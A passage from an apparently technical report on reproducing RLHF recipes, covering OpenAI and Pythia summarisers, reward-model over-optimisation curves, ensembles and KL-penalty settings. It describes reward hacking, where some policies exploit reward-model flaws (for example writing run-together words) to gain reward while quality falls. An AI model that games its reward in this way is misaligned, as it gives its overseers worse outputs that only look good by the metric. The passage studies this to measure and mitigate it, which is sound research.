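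Copying kept the summaries accurate. The authors judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only on human-written examples. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which would have taught the reward model to favour copying.

The Hugging Face team could not reproduce this behaviour. In the training run it described, the reward rose while the summaries showed signs of overfitting. The run took almost four days with the processors about 30 per cent busy, at a cost of roughly $3,000 at Amazon's price, and the team decided not to pursue summarisation further. The run appears to have used OpenAI's own program, since it took place on the machine that only that program required.

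This is weak evidence against the original finding, because the released code supports only the small model and offline data collection, in which labellers judge only the original model's outputs. OpenAI's smart copiers came from the 774-million-parameter model and online data collection, in which labellers kept judging the current policy's summaries and OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times.

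OpenAI's own offline summariser was also worse. Its Reddit summaries were often inaccurate, and labellers preferred the online version 64 per cent of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71 per cent according to its introduction. An outsider with only the released code could not have set up the experiment that produced the smart copiers. The claim is still classed as "reimplemented only", with a note that an attempt under different conditions failed.

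### Rebuilding the 2020 summariser

OpenAI's next summarisation recipe used GPT-3-style models and labels collected in large batches, and its models copied less of the source text than the earlier ones had. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times the size.

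OpenAI had released no training code for this recipe, so in 2024 a larger team, again led by Shengyi Huang, wrote its own from scratch. The team started from the open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds.

Huang's team used a single learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. OpenAI had tried at least seven learning rates for each of the first two stages, and its PPO rate for the 1.3B policy was five times as high. A recipe that works without such a search is easier to repeat, and its result is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of settings.

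The Pythia reward models matched held-out human labels 62.8 per cent of the time at 1B, 66.9 per cent at 2.8B and 68.9 per cent at 6.9B. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 72 per cent of the time on the training data, so these figures are better than they look. Accuracy rose by about 2.2 points for each doubling in model size, which is close to the 1.8 or so that OpenAI reported, given that the pretrained models were different.

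Accuracy varied widely around these averages from one batch of labels to another. The 1B reward model was right 77 per cent of the time on one batch and 51 per cent on another, which is about chance. Huang and colleagues point out that the held-out labels compare 241 different pairings of summary sources, while the training labels cover only 47, so many of the tested pairings were absent from training. OpenAI numbered the batches but published little about them, so outsiders cannot explain why some are so much harder than others.

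GPT-3.5 judged the policies by comparing their summaries with the ones the posters had written. Larger policies generally won more often, and the best 6.9B Pythia run won nearly 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 6.7B policy had won about 70 per cent of the time, but with human judges, so the ten-point gap does not show that the Pythia model is better.

Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's released 1.3B model through the same evaluation, which allows a fairer comparison. Their 2.8B and 6.9B models beat it, so the rebuilt recipe can produce policies at least comparable to OpenAI's when evaluated with GPT-3.5. The result doesn't show whether a Pythia model of the same size would match OpenAI's, because the winning models are larger and also differ from it in pretraining text and tokenization.

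Length also complicates the win rates. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, and GPT-3.5 chose the longer summaries more often, either because it was biased towards length or because they were better. When the team compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat SFT at every length. The same problem arose with human judges in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of their 6.7B policy's lead over the supervised model to length. The benefit of PPO over SFT, like the trend with size, is therefore a "finding replicated" with an AI judge, but only OpenAI has reported the human preference rates of 61 and 43 per cent.

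### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two of the 1B runs went badly wrong. Their KL from the reference model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

These runs succeeded by the recipe's own objective, reaching a higher penalised reward than the other 1B runs. The team used a penalty strength of 0.05, so a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model must have scored the run-together text highly enough to outweigh that penalty. This is over-optimisation, and a team watching only the reward would have picked one of these policies as its best.

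The reward models' accuracy didn't predict which policies would fail either. Across the four seeds, the 1B reward models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet some of the policies wrote normal summaries and others wrote unreadable ones. Rahtz had a similar problem with his reward predictor. Accuracy on existing responses says little about how a reward model will score the strange responses that a policy may find while optimizing for reward.

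OpenAI's papers show less of this variation, partly because of how the company chose its models. For each reward model in the 2020 work, it trained three to ten versions with different seeds and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out labels. This is a sensible way to build a good summariser, but an outsider who trains only one reward model with the published settings should expect it to be somewhat worse than the one in the paper.

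In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues repeated few of their training runs. One of their policies, trained on 2,500 descriptiveness labels, performed poorly, which they attributed to randomness in the reinforcement learning. Repeating the human labelling for several seeds was expensive, so they also warned that the advantage of online over offline collection in an automatic score for news summaries might be "largely noise". Randomness may also explain why their Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time.

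The 2024 team published its failed runs along with its successful ones. Anyone who gets run-together words from a 1B model can now compare the output with those failed runs before searching for a bug. A team that did only one run, and happened to use a seed that fails, might otherwise have concluded that OpenAI's recipe didn't work.

### What the code has to handle

Several implementation details of the PPO stage determine what the policy learns. One is how to score an unfinished summary. The reward model learns to score a summary at the end marker, a special token that closes the text. Its outputs at other tokens are untrained, and in the Pythia models they were almost always negative. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end marker therefore has no valid score.

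The rebuilt recipe gives a summary with no end marker a fixed score of −1. If there is an end marker, the code discards everything after it before calling the reward model. The rule encourages the policy to finish within the length limit, which was 48 tokens for OpenAI and 53 for Pythia. The 2019 recipe had a cruder version for its style tasks, which gave −1 if there was no full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

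Giving unfinished summaries a score of −1 deters the policy from producing them only if finished summaries score higher. In one example that Huang and colleagues published, the 6.9B reward model gave the 1B SFT model's finished summary −3.4 and the PPO model's 2.9. Early in training, a policy could therefore have scored higher on that post by never stopping. The rule's effect depends on where each laboratory sets the zero point of its reward scale.

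A common programming shortcut can also stop the policy from learning to end its responses. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so code fills the gaps with padding tokens, and many programmers reuse the end marker as the padding token. Because training ignores padding, it also ignores the real end markers, so the policy never learns to produce one and keeps writing until it hits the length limit. The 2024 team used a separate padding token to avoid this.

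In the 2019 recipe, the value function shared a network with the policy, except for its own last layer, which started at zero. Stiennon and colleagues gave it a separate network because updates to a shared one could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They initialized this network as a copy of the reward model so that its first predictions already reflected something about summary quality. In the 2024 rebuild, the trained value function acted like a reward model that scores every token.

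OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens advantages and rewards, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Whitening advantages centres them on zero and keeps the size of the updates steady. For rewards, the code then adds the original mean back. In the 2023 team's example of nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, whitening turns the largest into 3.15 in TensorFlow but 3.06 in PyTorch, whose default variance formula divides by eight instead of nine. With thousands of tokens in a batch, the difference would be negligible.

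Whether to whiten rewards at all matters more. When the 2024 team turned whitening on, the policies produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the summaries did about as well with whitening as without it. The formula may explain the shorter summaries. Take a 50-token summary with a reward of 4 on its last token and zero on the rest. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so after whitening each of the first 49 tokens has a reward of about −0.06. This creates a small, unintended penalty for each extra token.

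Dropout has to be off during PPO training because it makes the same policy give the same token different probabilities on different passes. This makes the KL penalty wrong, as well as the probability ratio, which should be exactly 1 before any update.

Temperature, which controls how random the sampled text is, must also be applied consistently. The 2019 code divides the model's raw outputs by the temperature both when it samples a response and when it computes the response's probability. When the 2023 team informally tried leaving out the second division, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

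### What the papers stated and what people had to guess

Some of these details appear in OpenAI's papers and others only in its code. OpenAI did not release the training code for its 2020 recipe, so outsiders had to guess a few details, usually by assuming that OpenAI had done the same thing as in 2019.

| Detail | Recipe | How outsiders knew it |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout during PPO | 2019 | Paper and code |
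| Score of −1 without a full stop in the right place | 2019 | Paper and code |
| Whitening of rewards and advantages | 2019 | Code only |
| Value function's last layer starts at zero | 2019 | Code only |
| Place where Adam adds ε | 2019 | The TensorFlow library |
| Separate value network, copied from the reward model | 2020 | Paper |
| Cutting long posts at a line break | 2020 | Paper and code |
| Whitening and no dropout | 2020 | Assumed from the 2019 recipe |
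| Score of −1 without an end marker | 2020 | Guess based on the 2019 recipe |
| Reusing the fine-tuning posts as PPO prompts | 2020 | Guess, which the paper contradicts |

It is hard to work out a training procedure from code written for running the finished model. In 2023 Huang and colleagues understood the 2020 code to stop generating at the end marker, but in 2024 they thought that it probably continued to a fixed length and then trimmed the result. The finished summary is the same either way.

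In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins described a similar problem among physicists trying to copy a new gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had relied on visits, phone calls or colleagues who moved between laboratories. The written sources lacked what he called tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without putting it into words, such as which part of the apparatus has to be exactly right.

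Some details missing from OpenAI's recipes were tacit in this sense. OpenAI's programmers had no reason to think about Adam's ε while everyone around them used TensorFlow. Other details were written down, but the reproducers overlooked or misread them.

The 2020 paper and the code probably agree on the starting weights of the reward model's last layer. The paper gives the distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the model's width, and the second number in this notation is usually the variance. That matches the code, which sets the standard deviation to 1/√(d + 1). Both Hugging Face teams thought the paper had left out the square root by mistake, probably because they read the second number as the standard deviation, which would make the two values differ by a factor of 36 for GPT-2.

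The mistake about PPO prompts had more effect on the experiment. The 2024 team guessed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 fine-tuning posts for PPO, and made about 8.6 passes over them. But according to an appendix to the 2020 paper, OpenAI used a larger set of 287,790 posts for PPO, because that stage needs no human-written summaries. OpenAI set aside about 5 per cent of these for validation and would have needed fewer than four passes over the rest to generate its million summaries. The Pythia policies therefore trained on less than half as many different posts as OpenAI's, and readers cannot tell from the published runs whether the extra variety would have changed the win rates or kept the two 1B runs from drifting.

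## Reward models and their over-optimisation

Over-optimisation limits every RLHF recipe. Past some point, more training raises the reward model's score but makes the responses worse, which ruined two of the 1B Pythia policies. That point depends heavily on how a laboratory built its reward model and on the labels it was trained on.

### InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for using the smaller model. It saved a lot of compute, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as PPO's value function. Outsiders have never had GPT-3's weights, so the instability is known only from OpenAI's own report.

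OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, with every one of the nine responses appearing in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because it kept meeting the same responses. OpenAI then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses:

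loss for one prompt = −[ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] · Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here K is the number of responses and the sum runs over all pairs. Lambert explains that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Grouping also takes less compute, since the reward model processes each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in.

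Lambert describes grouping as typical practice, but using it does not test whether shuffled pairs would have been worse. The claim about overfitting is therefore "reimplemented only". Anthropic's released pairs are little help in testing that claim, because the workers compared two responses at a time.

OpenAI also checked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labellers. The company split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the unseen group and 72.4 per cent on labellers from the training groups. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better. OpenAI never released these labels, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them.

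### Anthropic's forum data and calibration plots

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes preference model pretraining, a stage added before training on human labels in which the model learns to rank text from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Forum votes show which answers readers liked, and a reverted Wikipedia edit marks the vandalised version of a page as the worse one. Anthropic reported that this stage let the model learn more from each human label and often raised its final accuracy.

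Hugging Face has published preference data built from Stack Exchange, which gives outsiders some of what they need to test the claim but does not itself test it. *WorldPM* (2025), a paper from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, provides a better test. The team trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million forum preferences, then fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Starting from the forum-trained model broadly improved the results, by more than 5 per cent on many subtasks. The benefit of forum pretraining therefore counts as "finding replicated", though with different models and a different data mix.

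The *WorldPM* models became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers with more forum data and larger model sizes, but showed no such trend on subjective preferences. Forum votes may therefore be a limited guide to qualities such as tone, which RLHF is in large part meant to improve.

Anthropic also published calibration plots. A reward model is well calibrated if the gap between two responses' scores correctly predicts how often labellers will prefer the higher-scoring one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 should mean 73 per cent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) plots accuracy against this gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident,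 meaning that labellers preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied.

A reward model's good calibration on ordinary responses does not carry over to the high-scoring responses that training produces. Anthropic's final preference model picked the preferred response in 74 per cent of held-out pairs from Anthropic's earliest assistant, but in only 67 per cent of those from later RLHF policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so some of this drop would occur even with a perfect training method. Outsiders can draw similar plots for reward models they train on Anthropic's pairs, but they cannot test Anthropic's own models, so Anthropic's plots still count as "laboratory report only".

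### Noise in Anthropic's labels

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63 per cent of some 320 test pairs. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But Anthropic's way of collecting the data could also have made the labels noisier. It chose workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement. It did not expect workers to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. However, Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference, which probably removed some of the pairs that were hardest to judge.

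A simple calculation turns agreement into a rough error rate. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each judge independently gets it wrong with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 63 per cent then implies an error rate of about 25 per cent, and the 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies about 16 per cent. These figures overstate the number of mistakes if people want different things from an assistant.

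The 63 per cent figure depends on Anthropic's own staff, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly, though they could have new people relabel a sample of the released pairs. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept Anthropic's prompts but generated new responses and had other reward models label them, with error rates set at levels between about 5 and 45 per cent. This is a good way to study the effect of noise, but it does not measure how much noise Anthropic's data contains.

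### Measuring optimisation with best-of-n

To find out when a reward model stops being a good guide, researchers need to measure how hard they have optimised against it. They usually use the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial policy. They can calculate this divergence with a formula for best-of-n sampling, but have to estimate it from samples for reinforcement learning.

Rank all the responses a policy could give by their reward-model scores, and let u be the share that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

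KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Anthropic most often used n = 16 when it collected comparisons this way, which gives a KL divergence of ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

OpenAI's over-optimisation study treats this formula as exact, but the derivation assumes that no two responses tie. A language model can produce the same response twice, and choosing between identical responses doesn't change the output. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, both equally likely. Best-of-2 returns the better one three-quarters of the time, so its divergence from the original policy is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. Ahmad Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is an upper bound. The gap should be small for long responses, which rarely repeat, but could be large for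 a policy that almost always gives the same short answer.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai, Jones and colleagues found that the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. They suggested that this happens because a small change to a policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They took the linear relationship as a sign that most of RLHF training involves only changes small enough for this reasoning to hold, and guessed that the line might even be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL.

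*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reports a similar pattern in the scores of the reward models being optimised against. The pattern was not exact, because the reinforcement-learning curves bent early on and the best-of-n curves bent enough that a straight line fit them poorly. As an approximation, Anthropic's observation counts as "finding replicated".

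Later theory supports the guess about an upper limit, at least in a simple case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assumed that the true rewards of different responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that for any positive number t, a policy with divergence K from its starting point can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

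Choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). For best-of-16, K is 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92σ. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-16 with a perfect reward model would come close to the limit.

The same mathematics weakens Anthropic's other inference, that the straight line shows training made only small changes. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(br), where r is its score and b is a positive number, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average score rises by bσ² and the KL divergence is b²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL) for any b. A policy can therefore change a great deal and still stay on the line.

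### OpenAI's gold-model experiment

Asking people to judge the policy at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model instead, calling it the gold model and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments on the penalty itself.

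In one example, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

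With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold scores followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas measure the score relative to the starting policy. Each method has its own fitted α and β, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

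The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β · e^(α/β − 1)

If β is positive, both slopes decrease as d grows, so these points are maxima. By the paper's formula, the best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), but a figure caption mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score.

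Small errors in the constants matter much more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the KL at which its reward peaks depends on them exponentially. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the best-of-n peak from a KL of 1 to 1.56, and the reinforcement-learning peak from 7.4 to 20. A team would need to know α and β very accurately to use the formula to decide when to stop PPO.

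The evidence for the best-of-n formula is also better than for the reinforcement-learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted in an experiment up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing the full curves. It cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either predicted later scores less well or needed another constant.

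Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as their size grew. More data also raised gold scores, though the fitted constants did not follow a clean formula as the data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so the same KL represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods.

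Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises on average by two-thirds as much as the proxy score, and it never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

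### Outside tests of the curves

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating human feedback. When they varied proxy size and the amount of data in best-of-n runs, averaged over five seeds, the gold score followed trends similar to OpenAI's. In PPO runs with different amounts of data, the gold score also declined as optimisation continued.

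They flipped 25 per cent of the labels because over-optimisation in best-of-n was otherwise hard to observe at the values of n their compute allowed. The largest n was 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, and answering 1,000 prompts at that setting took about 700 GPU hours.

They justified the noise by noting that human annotators often disagree on about 25 per cent of pairs. But by the calculation used above for Anthropic's labels, two annotators who each mislabel 25 per cent of pairs would disagree on 37.5 per cent of them. An error rate of only about 15 per cent would produce 25 per cent disagreement. The added noise is therefore higher than the disagreement they cite implies, though close to what Anthropic's 63 per cent agreement implies. Their result is good evidence that over-optimisation occurs with open models and noisy labels, and weaker evidence for OpenAI's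 noise-free best-of-n curves.

Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs did not predict whether it would be over-optimised. In one set of five reward models, the one with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. OpenAI had reported weak evidence that reward models with equal losses would be equally robust. In the Pythia summarisation runs, reward models with nearly identical accuracies similarly led to very different policies.

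*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gold score rose and then fell under PPO with OPT, another family of open models. The experiments used a 1.3B proxy, a 6.7B gold model and three seeds.

Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly on preference pairs. In place of a gold score, they used win rates based on GPT-4's choices between responses. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. This support for the formula is surprising because a win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a gold score has no such limit.

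Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of data, for which OpenAI had given no formula. They used a 70B reward model for the gold scores and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the noise-free best-of-n runs with the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M.

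The exact formula is less certain than these figures suggest, because log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent in the same runs. The square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The experiment raised M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts. Still, each further improvement seems to need many times more data. The fit was good from 600 comparisons upwards, with little sign of OpenAI's threshold at 2,000, though these models were much newer than OpenAI's.

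Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier studied over-optimisation using human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and diverged later, and larger reward models were more robust. The second model may share some of the first one's mistakes, so this test could miss some over-optimisation.

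| OpenAI's claim | Outside evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score rises, then falls | Coste and colleagues, with best-of-n and PPO; Ahmed and colleagues, with PPO | Finding replicated |
| Larger reward models do better | Coste and colleagues, with best-of-n; Anthropic's split-data test | Finding replicated |
| More comparisons help | Coste and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | Finding replicated |
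| Reinforcement learning follows d(α − β log d) | Good fit for direct alignment algorithms, but not tested with PPO | Reimplemented only |
| Best-of-n follows d(α − βd) | Similar shape, but no outside fit of the formula | Reimplemented only |
| Policy size barely moves the peak | None; OpenAI tried two sizes | Laboratory report only |

### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. If the five models score a response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, the average is 1.4, the lowest score is 0.9, and the variance-penalised average is 1.08 with λ = 0.5. One faulty model can pull up the average, but it has much less influence on the lowest score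 or the penalised average.

With best-of-n, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation at every n tested, but the plain average failed when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

For the 44-million-parameter proxies with noisy labels, ensembles raised the final best-of-n gold score by about 75 per cent. This figure exaggerates the improvement because the percentage depends on where the score's zero point lies. When Coste and colleagues compared responses prompt by prompt, the gold model gave the ensemble's response a higher score than a single model's only about 58 per cent of the time.

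Five reward models also use a lot of memory. Ahmed and colleagues used one model with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. This performed about as well as three separate models. DeepMind has tried averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

Ensembles fail if all their members make the same mistake. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google put their conclusion in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Eisenstein's team found that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately with different seeds. Models that share their pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning are more likely to make the same mistakes. However, separate pretraining takes far more compute, which makes ensembles much less appealing as a low-compute alternative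 to a larger reward model.

Sun and colleagues proposed a way to repeat this kind of experiment with less compute. They estimate that one typical best-of-500 evaluation requires six million passes through a reward model and can take over 100 GPU hours. They stored each response as a list of numbers produced by a language model, then trained small reward models on those lists in minutes without a GPU. Their ensemble experiment averages the scores of ten such models, so it does not test the cautious rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

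### What human judges have tested

None of these outside tests had people judge the responses. The AlpacaFarm gold model was trained on human preferences, but a policy can exploit its mistakes too. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their study, because a gold model can be used to measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

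The human evidence of over-optimisation comes from the laboratories. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, labellers' preference for the policy's summaries rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The gold-model curves have the same shape, but the human result comes from one task at one laboratory.

Anthropic had crowd workers compare snapshots of its policies taken during training. Its formula converts a one-point lead in preference-model score to a predicted win rate of 73 per cent. The policies improved, but the workers' choices did not match these predictions. Anthropic attributed a significant part of the mismatch to responses unlike those the preference model had trained on. OpenAI gives the same explanation for the falling gold score.

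Anthropic also used crowd workers to test its remedy, which is to collect new comparisons from the latest policies and retrain the preference model. It trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from its earliest assistant, and another using the same number split equally between that assistant, best-of-n responses and newer RLHF policies. The settings were otherwise identical, and the workers clearly preferred the second policy.

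Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining will raise the final gold score by β · d · log k if k rounds of training cover equal parts of the distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round. Four rounds would add 1.39βd. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the direction of this prediction but not necessarily its size, since it changed the mix of data in one training run and did not vary the number of rounds.

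## The KL penalty and the policy update

Collecting new comparisons, as Anthropic did, is an expensive way to limit over-optimisation. A KL penalty is much cheaper, and most RLHF papers mention one. But the phrase "with a KL penalty" doesn't specify the size of the coefficient β, whether β stays fixed during training, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, or which formula estimates the divergence.

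### What the laboratories stated

OpenAI's early papers answer most of these questions, though the answers vary by project. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI chose β ad hoc to reach a KL range it considered reasonable. The table lists what the laboratories' documents state.

| Recipe | Coefficient β | Fixed or adaptive | Placement | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
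| OpenAI 2019, style tasks | Starts at 0.15 (from the code) | Adaptive | Reward | Log-ratio (k1) |
| OpenAI 2019, summaries | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | Fixed | Reward | Log-ratio (k1) |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Varied between runs | Fixed within a run | Reward | Log-ratio (k1) |
| OpenAI 2021, books | Mostly 0.02, earlier also 0.01 and 0.03 | Fixed | Follows the 2020 recipe | Follows the 2020 recipe |
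| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | Fixed | Reward, at every token | Log-ratio (k1) |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | 0.001 | Fixed | Reward | Not specified in the formula |
| First Gemma report, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-4, gpt-oss, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The KL coefficients for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant are easier to compare than most because OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores without rescaling them, so a one-point lead meant the same predicted preference at both laboratories. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty cancels one point of reward for every 50 nats of KL (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). With Anthropic's β of 0.001, it takes 1,000 nats. Anthropic's policies typically stayed within 100 nats, so the penalty totalled less than 0.1 points,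 and Anthropic suggested that it might be unnecessary.

OpenAI found that the penalty mattered. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. Both reports may be right, because Anthropic's largest preference model had 52 billion parameters and InstructGPT's reward model had only 6 billion.

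Some outside evidence supports that explanation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that with a 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the KL coefficient β shrank. A 70B reward model was more robust and reached a higher score at a smaller β. The claim that the coefficient can be too small therefore counts as "finding replicated", while InstructGPT's best range remains "laboratory report only".

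The best β also depends on the judge. In the same experiments, AlpacaEval scores were highest at the lowest β tested. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which GPT-4 picks the better response, and the reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a policy that followed them closely should score well. A team that chose β by this benchmark would pick a value that made the model worse at other things.

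### OpenAI's adaptive controller

Because runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the original model, Ziegler and colleagues fixed a target for the KL in the style tasks and let a controller adjust β after every batch:

eₜ = clip( (KLₜ − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + K · eₜ)

Here eₜ is the relative error, clipped to ±20 per cent, and K sets how fast β adjusts. If the KL divergence is above its target, β rises, which strengthens the penalty.

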